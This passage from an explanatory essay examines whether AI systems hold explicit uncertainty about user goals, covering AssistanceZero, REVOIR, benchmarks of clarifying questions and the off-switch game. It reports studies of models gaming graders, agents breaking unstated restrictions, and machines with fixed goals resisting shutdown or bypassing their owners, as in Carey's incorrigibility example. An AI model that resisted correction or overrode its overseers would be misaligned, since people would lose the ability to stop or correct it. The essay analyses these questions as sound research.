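A model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Given the request about Leeds, it might give "Sure" a 99 per cent probability as the first word of its reply and still have no good basis for choosing between the coach and the flight. It might also split the probability between "cheap" and "inexpensive", which makes no difference to the traveller. The probabilities do contain some information about intent. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) points out that software can use them to score guesses about what a user means, but that irrelevant details such as typos and the length of the text often affect the scores.

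Stated confidence about facts is also different from uncertainty about the objective. A model that writes "I'm 80 per cent sure the last train leaves at 22:15" expresses uncertainty about the timetable. It could be certain of the timetable and still be uncertain whether the traveller would rather fly.

Some researchers train several reward models and measure how much their scores disagree. This disagreement affects the language model only during training, which turns it into changes in the model's weights. By the time somebody asks about Leeds, there are no probabilities left for the traveller's answer to update.

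A developer can also instruct the model not to assume it knows what the user wants. The model may well ask useful questions as a result, but the instruction contains no probabilities and stays the same whatever the traveller says.

### What developers have published

None of the rewards DeepSeek described for R1 and V3.2 is a stored distribution over what a user might want, and the 2026 survey of post-training doesn't list one among its sources of supervision. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a current reward model's score doesn't show whether it is a confident judgment or a guess.

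These descriptions show only that explicit uncertainty about the objective is missing from what developers have published. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose only part of their methods, so any of them could store probabilities over a user's goals in the software around a model without saying so.

### AssistanceZero

The strongest attempt to build the kind of machine the program proposes is AssistanceZero, which Laidlaw and colleagues presented in 2025. It helps people build houses in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person can see a plan of the finished house, but the assistant can't. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each holding one of ten kinds of block, including air. Both players gain a point whenever either places or removes a block correctly, and both lose one when either makes a mistake. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas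 earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a network directly from the rewards it earns. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan. When it couldn't, the basic version built none of the house and the best of four versions built about 7 per cent. They think the rewards were too noisy, partly because they also depended on what the person did. An assistant that can't yet guess the plan usually loses points when it places a block, so PPO quickly learned to build almost nothing.

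AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which house they want, so AssistanceZero has a neural network predict both. On each turn:

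1. The network takes in the history of the game and gives a probability for each kind of block at each location in the finished house.
2. It also gives a probability for each action the person might take next.
3. The search tries out sequences of actions, drawing the person's moves from these predictions. It scores each step by its average reward over the possible houses.
4. The assistant acts, the person acts, and the network produces new probabilities from the longer history.

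AssistanceZero therefore has explicit uncertainty about the objective. It handles 10^400 possible houses with only 11,000 probabilities, one for each of ten kinds of block at each of 1,100 locations. These are enough to calculate the average reward because each block is scored separately. The value of an essay or a holiday is harder to split into separate parts.

In tests with a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158. It did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search and let the trained network choose actions directly. Training had included planning over possible houses, but the network could then choose good actions without repeating that planning. A system could therefore behave as the program predicts without using stored probabilities to choose its actions,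 so its behaviour alone can't show whether it meets the definition.

The team also trained two assistants by imitation, as developers do in the early stages of making a language model. One learned to predict a builder's actions without seeing the plan. The other was the same network, trained further on recordings of an expert human assistant. A different simulated person needed 245 actions when working alone, 240 and 241 with these assistants, and 179 with AssistanceZero.

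This comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the recordings of the expert covered only nine games, and companies fine-tune language models on far more examples. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, because a rater would struggle to judge a single action, such as moving left instead of up. The experiment is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant on this scale, but not that it would beat the method companies use.

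In a study with real players, sixteen people each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. They then built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in an order that varied between participants. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, against 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had misplaced several blocks and the person broke one or two, it would break the rest.

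### From blocks to language

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the same approach could train a language model. The players' actions would be messages in a conversation, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the judge would have the real task description, the assistant would gain little by fooling the simulated user. But it might still learn to fool the judge, as models have learned to fool other graders.

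*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) comes fairly close to this. It trains an assistant with simulated users who hold back details of what they want, and rewards it according to how much of that detail it recovers. Some users are patient, and others may stop answering at an unknown point. The training updates the assistant's weights based on everything it writes, including its reasoning. Any uncertainty it learns would therefore be in its weights and written reasoning, not necessarily in a list of probabilities that anyone could inspect.

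The set of possible goals is also much harder to describe when an assistant works with language than when it works with a grid of blocks. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), which Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, argues that existing assistance games can't represent the open-ended, changing preferences of people who use language models. It extends the theory to goals written in ordinary language.

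Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant along these lines, called REVOIR. A language model writes several guesses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. When the user says something new, REVOIR can keep, drop, replace or reweight each guess. It then estimates whether asking a question or acting immediately would give the better result on average, taking into account the burden on the user.

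REVOIR roughly meets the definition of explicit objective uncertainty, but it uses a language model's scores instead of properly calculated probabilities. If none of its guesses is close to what the user wants, reweighting them with Bayes' rule won't help until the language model proposes a better one.

In one test, REVOIR planned meals in a simulated household for people with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. It satisfied between 56 and 59 per cent of these preferences using a language model with no extra training but with examples of other people's preferences in its prompt. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied about 44 per cent. The users were simulated here too, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say testing REVOIR with real people is an important next step.

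### Reward models that can be unsure

Other work from 2026 adds uncertainty to RLHF itself, to prevent training from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. If several reward models disagree about an answer, a high average score for that answer may be a mistake.

Hahami and colleagues work out how to adjust the score. If an answer's possible rewards follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², their cautious rule replaces them with

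μ − σ²/(2β)

where β is the usual RLHF penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Let β be 1. Suppose answer A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while answer B has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A's adjusted score is 1.5 and B's is 1.78, so training favours B even though A has the higher average. Two older rules, taking the average of several reward models and taking the lowest of their scores, turn out to be the extreme cases of a more general version of this formula.

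The theory doesn't show that caution is always right. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version that adds σ²/(2β) instead of subtracting it, so uncertainty raises an answer's score. The subtraction comes from a decision to guard against the reward model's errors. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments comparing the two rules.

Whichever rule a developer picks, each answer gets a single score, and training pushes the model to raise it. This is the averaging step from the Leeds example with an adjustment for risk. It may improve the fixed objective, but it doesn't let the finished model learn what a particular user wants.

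Pan and colleagues train a reward model to give each answer a range instead of a single score. In their example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. An ordinary reward model gives a good short answer 8 and a long one full of buzzwords 20. A common training method compares each answer with its group's average, which is 9 here, so it makes the good answer less likely and the long one more likely. Pan and colleagues' model gives the long answer a wide range, so that answer has little effect on training.

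Pan and colleagues tested their method on three sets of ratings. For the half of the answers it was most confident about, it explained 54, 79 and 99 per cent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 53, 77 and 96 per cent for the best results from existing methods. In their abstract, they also claim that the method reduces reward hacking, but these experiments measured only how well it predicted ratings. They leave broader tests of its effect on RLHF training to future work.

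A wide range can also arise because people want different things. Travellers who wanted the cheapest trip would rate the coach highly, and those who wanted the fastest would rate it badly. Pan and colleagues' method would learn less from ratings of the coach, whereas the program's machine would try to find out which kind of traveller it was serving.

### Why developers leave it out

One possible reason is computational difficulty. Laidlaw and colleagues note that making decisions under uncertainty about rewards is generally considered computationally intractable. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, studies a game that a person and an assistant play repeatedly, where only the person can see the relevant facts and the assistant sees only the person's actions. Its efficient algorithms guarantee 1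 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best joint strategy could have achieved in hindsight, minus a shortfall. Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

This limit applies to guarantees, and particular problems can be much easier. AssistanceZero worked by combining a learned network with search, and REVOIR works by looking only one step ahead. REVOIR also doesn't need an unreasonable amount of computation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared it with running an ordinary assistant several times and choosing the best result. To beat REVOIR's better configurations, the ordinary assistant had to produce up to two to four times as much text. Companies already let models reason at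 length before answering, so the extra computation probably isn't the whole explanation.

A more serious obstacle is that a machine in an assistance game needs a good model of how people with different goals would behave, or it can't interpret what it sees. In RLHF, a rater compares two answers and the developer never has to predict what a user will do next. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that how a robot should update its probabilities depends on the person's whole strategy, because the same action can mean different things from different people. Its running example has only two possible goals, each a shape to build from blocks, and leaves out moves that would be very unlikely under either goal.

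Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models of a human builder. The two designed only to score well finished about 97 per cent of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42 per cent. Assistants trained with these two models did worst. Models that imitated people were more realistic move by move but built too slowly. The best models combined imitation with planning. In the talk *AI* (2024), Russell said that understanding how real people fall short of rationality was still "really important" work, as was handling many people and many machines at once. He did not think assistance games were ready to replace ChatGPT or Gemini.

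Language models have reduced this obstacle because they can simulate the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people check their simulated user's decisions to accept or reject an answer, and the people agreed in 72 of 89 cases. But a simulated user may be more patient and better at explaining itself than a real one. A developer can also avoid the problem by not inferring goals at all, as *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* does.

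Companies may also lose little by leaving out explicit uncertainty. Suppose that correcting a wrong booking, like answering a question, takes 1 off the value the traveller to Leeds gets. An assistant that always books the coach will be right half the time, so the traveller gets either 10 or 9, which averages 9.5. An assistant that asks first always delivers 9. The guessing assistant does better, and it only has to obey corrections, without storing any probabilities. Similarly, when simulated users could correct an answer, REVOIR often estimated no benefit from asking first.

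Much of what people ask chatbots for is easy to correct in this way. But if the ticket is non-refundable, guessing the coach is worth only 5 on average, while asking is still worth 9. The penalty for leaving out uncertainty should therefore grow as companies sell agents that do things people can't undo. This argument is based on incentives, not on data about what buyers have done, but it fits the timing well, since chatbots became a large market before agents did.

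### Whether language models are already uncertain

Another possibility is that language models already have this uncertainty, so developers don't need to add it. To predict text by people with different aims, a network has to learn which aims are likely given the words so far. If the person going to Leeds mentions a student discount, "cheapest" becomes a better guess than "fastest", and a language model can probably infer this without storing a number for either.

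REVOIR provides some support for this. Its guesses and their weights come from ordinary language models, so these models must contain a fair amount of information about what people might mean. Even with no examples of other people's preferences, REVOIR satisfied about as many preferences in the household test as an assistant that always asked. But the same kinds of model use this information much less without REVOIR's software. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prompted the models in a standard way to reason and then act, the models rarely asked for clarification and answered less accurately.

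Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages a model from hedging or asking what the user meant because it rewards single, highly rated answers, but they did not test this claim. It is mathematically plausible, since RLHF can turn a 60–40 split among raters into a 98–2 split in the model's answers. However, a model that nearly always gives one answer may still contain the information that many people wanted the other.

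The closest evidence comes from tests of GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, the model sought very few clarifications, and other reasoning models showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that the models used the extra reasoning to improve their answers rather than to consider whether they needed more information. This suggests that longer reasoning does not by itself make a model act on its uncertainty. It doesn't show that RLHF is responsible, because the tests varied how long a finished model reasoned, not its training. Testing RLHF's effect would require comparing the same model before and after it.

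The household test is evidence that some of the uncertainty remains after post-training. REVOIR's guesses in that test came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and they beat the model fine-tuned for the task.

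## Asking before acting

Russell's prediction that an uncertain machine will ask applies only when the answer is worth more than the trouble of getting it.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a request has two possible readings, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Acting on the right one is worth 1, and acting on the wrong one is worth 0. Asking a question subtracts c from this value, and the user always answers correctly. A machine that acts immediately on the more likely reading gets 0.6 on average, and a machine that asks first gets 1 − c, so the machine should ask if c is below 0.4. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.05, and even a small interruption may outweigh the benefit of asking.

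In general, if the likelier reading has probability p and getting it right is worth V, the machine should ask when

c < (1 − p) × V

A question that costs 0.2 isn't worth asking when p is 0.95 and V is 1, but it is when V is 10.

Decision theorists call the gain from an answer the value of information. It depends on whether the answer could change the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent planning a blend of sweets from outdated prices. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend the same, so asking about it gains nothing. The true price of maltose changes the best blend, so the agent should find it out.

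A machine that rarely asks may be good at predicting what people want, or it may be overconfident. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but the machine assigns them 0.95 and 0.05. Acting on the right meaning is worth 1, acting on the wrong one is worth 0, and asking first lowers the payoff by 0.1. The machine expects 0.95 from acting immediately and 0.9 from asking, so it acts, and gets only 0.6 on average. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) argues that agents need well-calibrated probabilities to decide well between asking and acting. Counting questions can distinguish good prediction from overconfidence only if the requests are so ambiguous that the model has no way to guess what the user left out.

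### How often models ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous questions, often 60 to 80 per cent, when told to judge whether each question was ambiguous. Without that instruction, they nearly always answered the question. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions.

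Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, which makes their recognition of ambiguity less impressive. They were also fairly old models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A wrong guess about a film does little harm. Besides asking or guessing, a model can state an assumption and carry on, which takes up little of the user's time and still lets them correct a mistake. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, has a separate category for agents that do this.

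Wrong guesses cost more in long jobs. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, took jobs that models could already do, deleted details from the instructions, and ran agents on the results to see which deletions mattered. They also gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user. In 100 jobs that involved operating other software, the agents did much better with the tool:

| Model | Runs in which it asked | Success without the tool | Success with the tool |
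|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

With complete instructions, the models succeeded on 87 to 100 per cent of the original jobs, where a job counts as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

GPT-5.2 probably asked too much. It asked in 97 per cent of runs, so it must have asked in most of the fifth of jobs where agents could reliably work out the missing detail. A language model reviewed the questions and found unnecessary ones in 38 per cent of the runs where GPT-5.2 asked any, the highest share of any model. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of runs, Gemini 3 Pro in 12 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11 per cent, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 also gained the most from the tool on these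 repairs. Its score rose from 69 to 91 per cent, while Sonnet 4.5's stayed at 79.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) makes guessing almost useless. Each of its 300 software and database tasks contains three to five gaps or contradictions, many of which come to light only after the agent has started work. With complete information, four frontier models solved 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to find the gaps and ask about them, they solved 5 to 39 per cent. On the software tasks, they solved 67 to 85 per cent with complete information and 1 to 9 per cent when they had to ask.

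These results make the models look worse at asking than they are, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on the database tasks, resolved 61 per cent of the gaps. If it resolved each gap independently at that rate, it would resolve all four gaps in a four-gap task only about 14 per cent of the time. But GPT-5.3-Codex resolved only 14 per cent of the individual gaps in the same tasks, and the strict scoring can't explain that low rate.

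Agents seem especially unlikely to ask about what they are allowed to do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes versions of 48 tasks with unclear or missing goals, background information or restrictions. When a restriction was missing, agents finished the task in 77.5 per cent of runs, about as often as with full instructions, but they broke the restriction every time they finished. An agent with no sign that a rule exists has little reason to ask about it, so these runs aren't a fair test of asking. The versions with an unclear restriction are fairer because they gave agents some warning. Agents stayed within the rules in only 46.6 per cent of those runs, compared with 98.7 per cent with complete instructions.

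### Asking about the right things

Tang and colleagues tested more directly whether agents ask the questions that are worth asking. In their 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, a simulated person knows several facts that the agent's records leave out. The researchers used optimisation software to calculate what not knowing each fact could cost:

cost of not knowing = the smallest, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact is true, loss if it is false)

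The best possible plan has a loss of 0, and a plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. If one plan is best whether or not the fact is true, the formula gives 0. It uses the worst case, whereas a machine in an assistance game would weight the cases by their probabilities. But both assign zero value to a fact that can't change the plan.

The team also paired many of the useful facts with similar facts that made no difference. In one task, learning that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 changes the best plan, but learning that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 doesn't. An agent that works out what its plan depends on should uncover more of the useful facts than the irrelevant ones, while one that asks about everything will uncover both kinds equally often.

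The agents showed only a slight preference for useful facts. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the useful facts and 32 to 41 per cent of the useless ones. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. The preference disappeared on all but two of the larger tasks, which Tang and colleagues analysed separately. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task there but learned only 37 per cent of the useful facts. Across all the tasks, 58 per cent of its first plans were impossible to carry out, and the other three models did worse.

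The tasks are harder than ordinary conversation in one respect, because the simulated person answers only questions about a particular person or object. A general question like "Any other constraints?" gets no useful reply, though a real dispatcher would probably mention a vehicle that has to be back early. The study also has no comparison with human planners, who might struggle to see which facts matter in a large scheduling problem.

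Simulated users can also make agents look better than they are. In 79 sessions with 19 people, Tang and colleagues found that 43 per cent of people's replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7 per cent of an ordinary simulated user's replies. The team therefore built a simulated user that withheld facts roughly as often as people did, and used it in the main tests. Many other studies of asking use simulated users that nobody has compared with people in this way.

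### Training models to ask

Several research teams have trained models to ask better questions, but they reward different things. Trinh and colleagues' reward is based on precision, the share of a model's questions that are relevant, and recall, the share of the gaps it resolves. They combine these as

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolved 80 per cent of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8 per cent of them relevant, would score 14.5 per cent. Trinh and colleagues report that training a mid-sized model on this kind of reward improved both its questions and its success rate, and that the improvement carried over between software and database tasks.

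*Asking What Matters* (2026) rewards questions that are relevant to a software task and that the user can answer. Its model succeeded about as often as GPT-5 but asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) rewards questions that draw out information the model didn't already have. In *SpeakRL* (2025), another language model judges the quality of each question.

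*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) measures how much a clarification helps a separate, fixed model predict the correct answer. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the correct answer's probability with the clarification to its probability without it. A clarification that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.6 gives a reward of ln 3, or about 1.1.

An assistance game needs no separate reward for asking questions. Rewarding questions directly may produce the same behaviour, but it gives the model a new score to exploit. The model could learn to ask questions that impress a judge, or to collect information that doesn't affect the decision. A reward based on the correct answer avoids some of these problems, but the developer must know that answer during training.

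### Claude Code and the companies' rules

Evidence from real use comes mainly from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex tasks the agent asked a question in 16.4 per cent of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1 per cent.

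The comparison with interruptions doesn't show whether Claude Code asked at the right times. Users aren't watching constantly, and by default they approve each action before it happens, so they can stop the agent without interrupting it. When users did interrupt, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of cases). Claude Code should perhaps have asked in some of these cases.

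Many of the agent's stops also had little to do with uncertainty about what the user wanted:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

In just under half of the stops, the agent asks the user to choose an approach or clarify a vague request. These stops come closest to Russell's prediction. An agent that asks for a password, by contrast, may already know exactly what the user wants.

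Anthropic was measuring its own product, and it used Claude to classify the tasks and the reasons for stopping. It had a commercial interest in showing that its agent asks for help, but it also cautioned that Claude may ask unnecessary questions, stop at the wrong moments, or behave differently because of features such as Plan Mode. A better test would measure how often the user's answer changed what Claude did next, and whether users were glad it had asked.

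The study also found that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through Anthropic's service for software developers appeared to be irreversible, so asking first would probably have helped little in most cases. But this figure doesn't measure how well agents handle the irreversible actions.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also written rules about asking. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, told models talking with a user to ask instead of guessing if a request was unclear in a way that mattered. A 2025 version generally favored attempting the task, stating assumptions and asking questions where appropriate, but it told agents that were unsure of a user's goals to avoid serious mistakes they couldn't reverse. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It adds that waiting for an answer during a long task can waste a lot of time, and that pausing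 is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. Both companies therefore tell models to consider roughly the same factors as those in the formula, but they leave the weighing to the model's judgment.

### Calculation or learned behaviour

Russell's prediction does well for machines that calculate the value of a question. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents weigh the expected benefit of each question against the effort it would demand from the user. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method matched or beat the best of the simpler rules they had tuned by hand. But they programmed the agents to ask when the expected benefit exceeded the effort, so the agents' questions are weak evidence that the incentive would produce questions on its own. AssistanceZero is closer to what Russell meant, since its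 designers gave it no separate reward for learning about the person, but it couldn't ask questions in words.

Commercial models are harder to assess. If they weigh the value of a question, they should ask less when questions are a burden to the user and more when a lot depends on the answer. Pu and colleagues found this pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 300 runs, it asked 266 questions when told in the prompt that the user was waiting to help, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive.

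But one prompt included an instruction not to guess, and the other included an instruction to interrupt only if going ahead would lead to a factual failure, so Sonnet 4.5 may have been following instructions. Instructions explain less of the difference between tasks. Even with the same prompt, the model asked more when it needed the missing detail to succeed than when it could work the detail out, so it must have had some ability to tell when an answer mattered, whether or not it calculated anything.

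Other results fit a calculation less well. Huang and colleagues ran the same five models on the same tasks in four harnesses, the software that runs a model as an agent. The models asked questions in 26.6 per cent of runs with NullClaw, but in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent with the other three harnesses. A harness can change what a model sees and how easily it can ask, so some variation would be reasonable. But the users' goals were the same and the researchers never answered the questions, so it is hard to see why asking should have been worth so much more in NullClaw.

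Rates also vary between studies of similar tasks. Pu and colleagues found that, in a simulated office, GPT-5.2 asked in 87 per cent of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 32 per cent. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which drew on the same collection of tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions and Gemini 3 Flash never did. The tasks may have differed somewhat, but it would be risky to treat any one of these rates as a measure of a model's uncertainty.

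The best-supported explanation for much of the asking in commercial products is that the models were trained to ask. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published anything describing a model that stores a probability distribution over users' goals and uses it to decide when to ask. If training has nonetheless taught these models to weigh uncertainty, they do it poorly, since even GPT-6.1 Sol was only slightly better at uncovering facts that would change its plan than facts that wouldn't. Commercial agents now ask before acting, as Russell hoped machines would, but there is little evidence that they ask because they are uncertain about users' goals.

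## Accepting correction and shutdown

Russell claims that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He also claims that being unsure what people want gives a machine a reason to leave its off-switch working.

Neither half assumes that machines want to live. In their paper on the off-switch, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that a robot completely indifferent between life and death could still protect itself, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. Evidence for the first half therefore doesn't have to show that a machine wants to survive.

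### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action that is worth u to a person. The robot doesn't know u, which is positive if the action would be better for the person than switching the robot off, and negative if it would be worse. The robot can do one of three things:

1. It can act immediately, without giving the person a chance to object. This pays E[u], the average value of u under the robot's beliefs.
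2. It can switch itself off, which pays 0.
3. It can tell the person what it plans to do and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the person knows u and always chooses correctly. Waiting then yields u when u is positive and 0 when u is negative, so its expected value is E[max(u, 0)]. Because max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, its expected value can't be lower than E[u] or 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better than both if the robot assigns some probability to u being positive and some to u being negative.

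For example, an assistant is considering cancelling a subscription that its owner seems to have forgotten. It sees a 0.9 probability that cancelling is worth +10, and a 0.1 probability that the owner still needs the subscription and cancelling is worth −20. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the owner will block the cancellation if it is a mistake.

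Now suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whichever choice is right. Waiting then pays

0.9 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 20 × ε = 9 − 11ε

This is less than 7 once ε exceeds 2/11, or about 0.18, so the assistant stops deferring at that point. The more confident the assistant is, the fewer errors it will put up with:

| Assistant's confidence that cancelling is right | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the owner never errs | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
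|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The last row shows the machine with a fixed goal. It gains nothing by waiting for its owner, even if the owner never makes mistakes. If the owner might make one, the machine has a reason to bypass them.

Bypassing a person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. They also used a more forgiving model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person lets the action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), where a larger β means worse judgment. If β is 5, the owner of the subscription wrongly blocks a good cancellation about 12 per cent of the time but allows a bad one only about 2 per cent of the time. Waiting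 is then worth about 7.9, so the assistant still waits. If β is 10, waiting is worth only about 6.3, so the assistant doesn't wait. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

A robot that is less confident than its evidence warrants does less for its owner, so a designer can't just make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from. They also noted that in their model the switch is the robot's only source of information about u. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn about u from those sources and then decide for itself.

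### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs are sound, but a shutdown button is most useful when something in the machine has gone wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when those beliefs are wrong. In its example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a safe action is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. This robot expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing the person does, including telling it to shut down, can change its decision. If θ is 1, the person loses 50. The probability that the robot has the error and θ is 1 is 5 per cent, so the average loss is 2.5, which is more than the person can gain in all other cases.

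If engineers hard-wire the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, the person can recommend the safe action and shut down any robot that ignores the advice. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But hard-wiring also fails if the faulty robot can avoid situations where the instruction applies. Carey therefore wanted a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, inside a system with no incentive to remove it. The discussion at *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* includes the reply that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. That is fair, but people need the off-switch most when the rest of the system has errors of this kind.

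The person in the theorem also knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which Russell co-wrote, dropped this assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code that will delete files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

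| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person should approve only on the new system, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even a perfect assistant working for a perfectly rational person will sometimes bypass the off switch, and the person benefits.

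The assistant could solve this by telling the person which code it has. The person could then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. But Garber and colleagues also prove that limited communication, or giving the person more information, can sometimes make the assistant defer less. An assistant that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer. This is a concern for the program because the machines people most need to be able to switch off may be the ones that know the most.

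*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds two objections from decision theory. The first is that the machine may not value learning. The off-switch theorem resembles the statistician I. J. Good's earlier proof that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. Good's proof assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. A machine designed to give extra weight to worst cases may prefer to avoid information that could mislead it. A machine is also unlikely to be certain of updating correctly, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

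Neth's other objection is that people send misleading signals. They may lie or deceive themselves, or the machine may mishear them. In his example, an assistant assigns equal probability to every value from −10 to 90 for what a hotel booking is worth to the assistant's owner. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a perfectly reliable answer is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2 per cent of answers are misleading, the assistant should book rather than defer. It would still be willing to listen to the owner first, but it would book regardless of the answer.

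An assistant that ignores its owner for this reason behaves sensibly if its initial beliefs are reasonable. But the program started from the premise that it is hard to write down what people want, and Neth points out that it is presumably just as hard to write down the right initial beliefs about what they want.

Despite these objections, the theorem's main idea still holds. Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer that a machine with a fixed goal lacks. But the objections refute the claim in *Human Compatible* that uncertain machines "will necessarily defer to humans". How much a machine defers depends on its beliefs, on how reliable people are, and on what each side knows.

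### Whether a fixed goal leads to resistance

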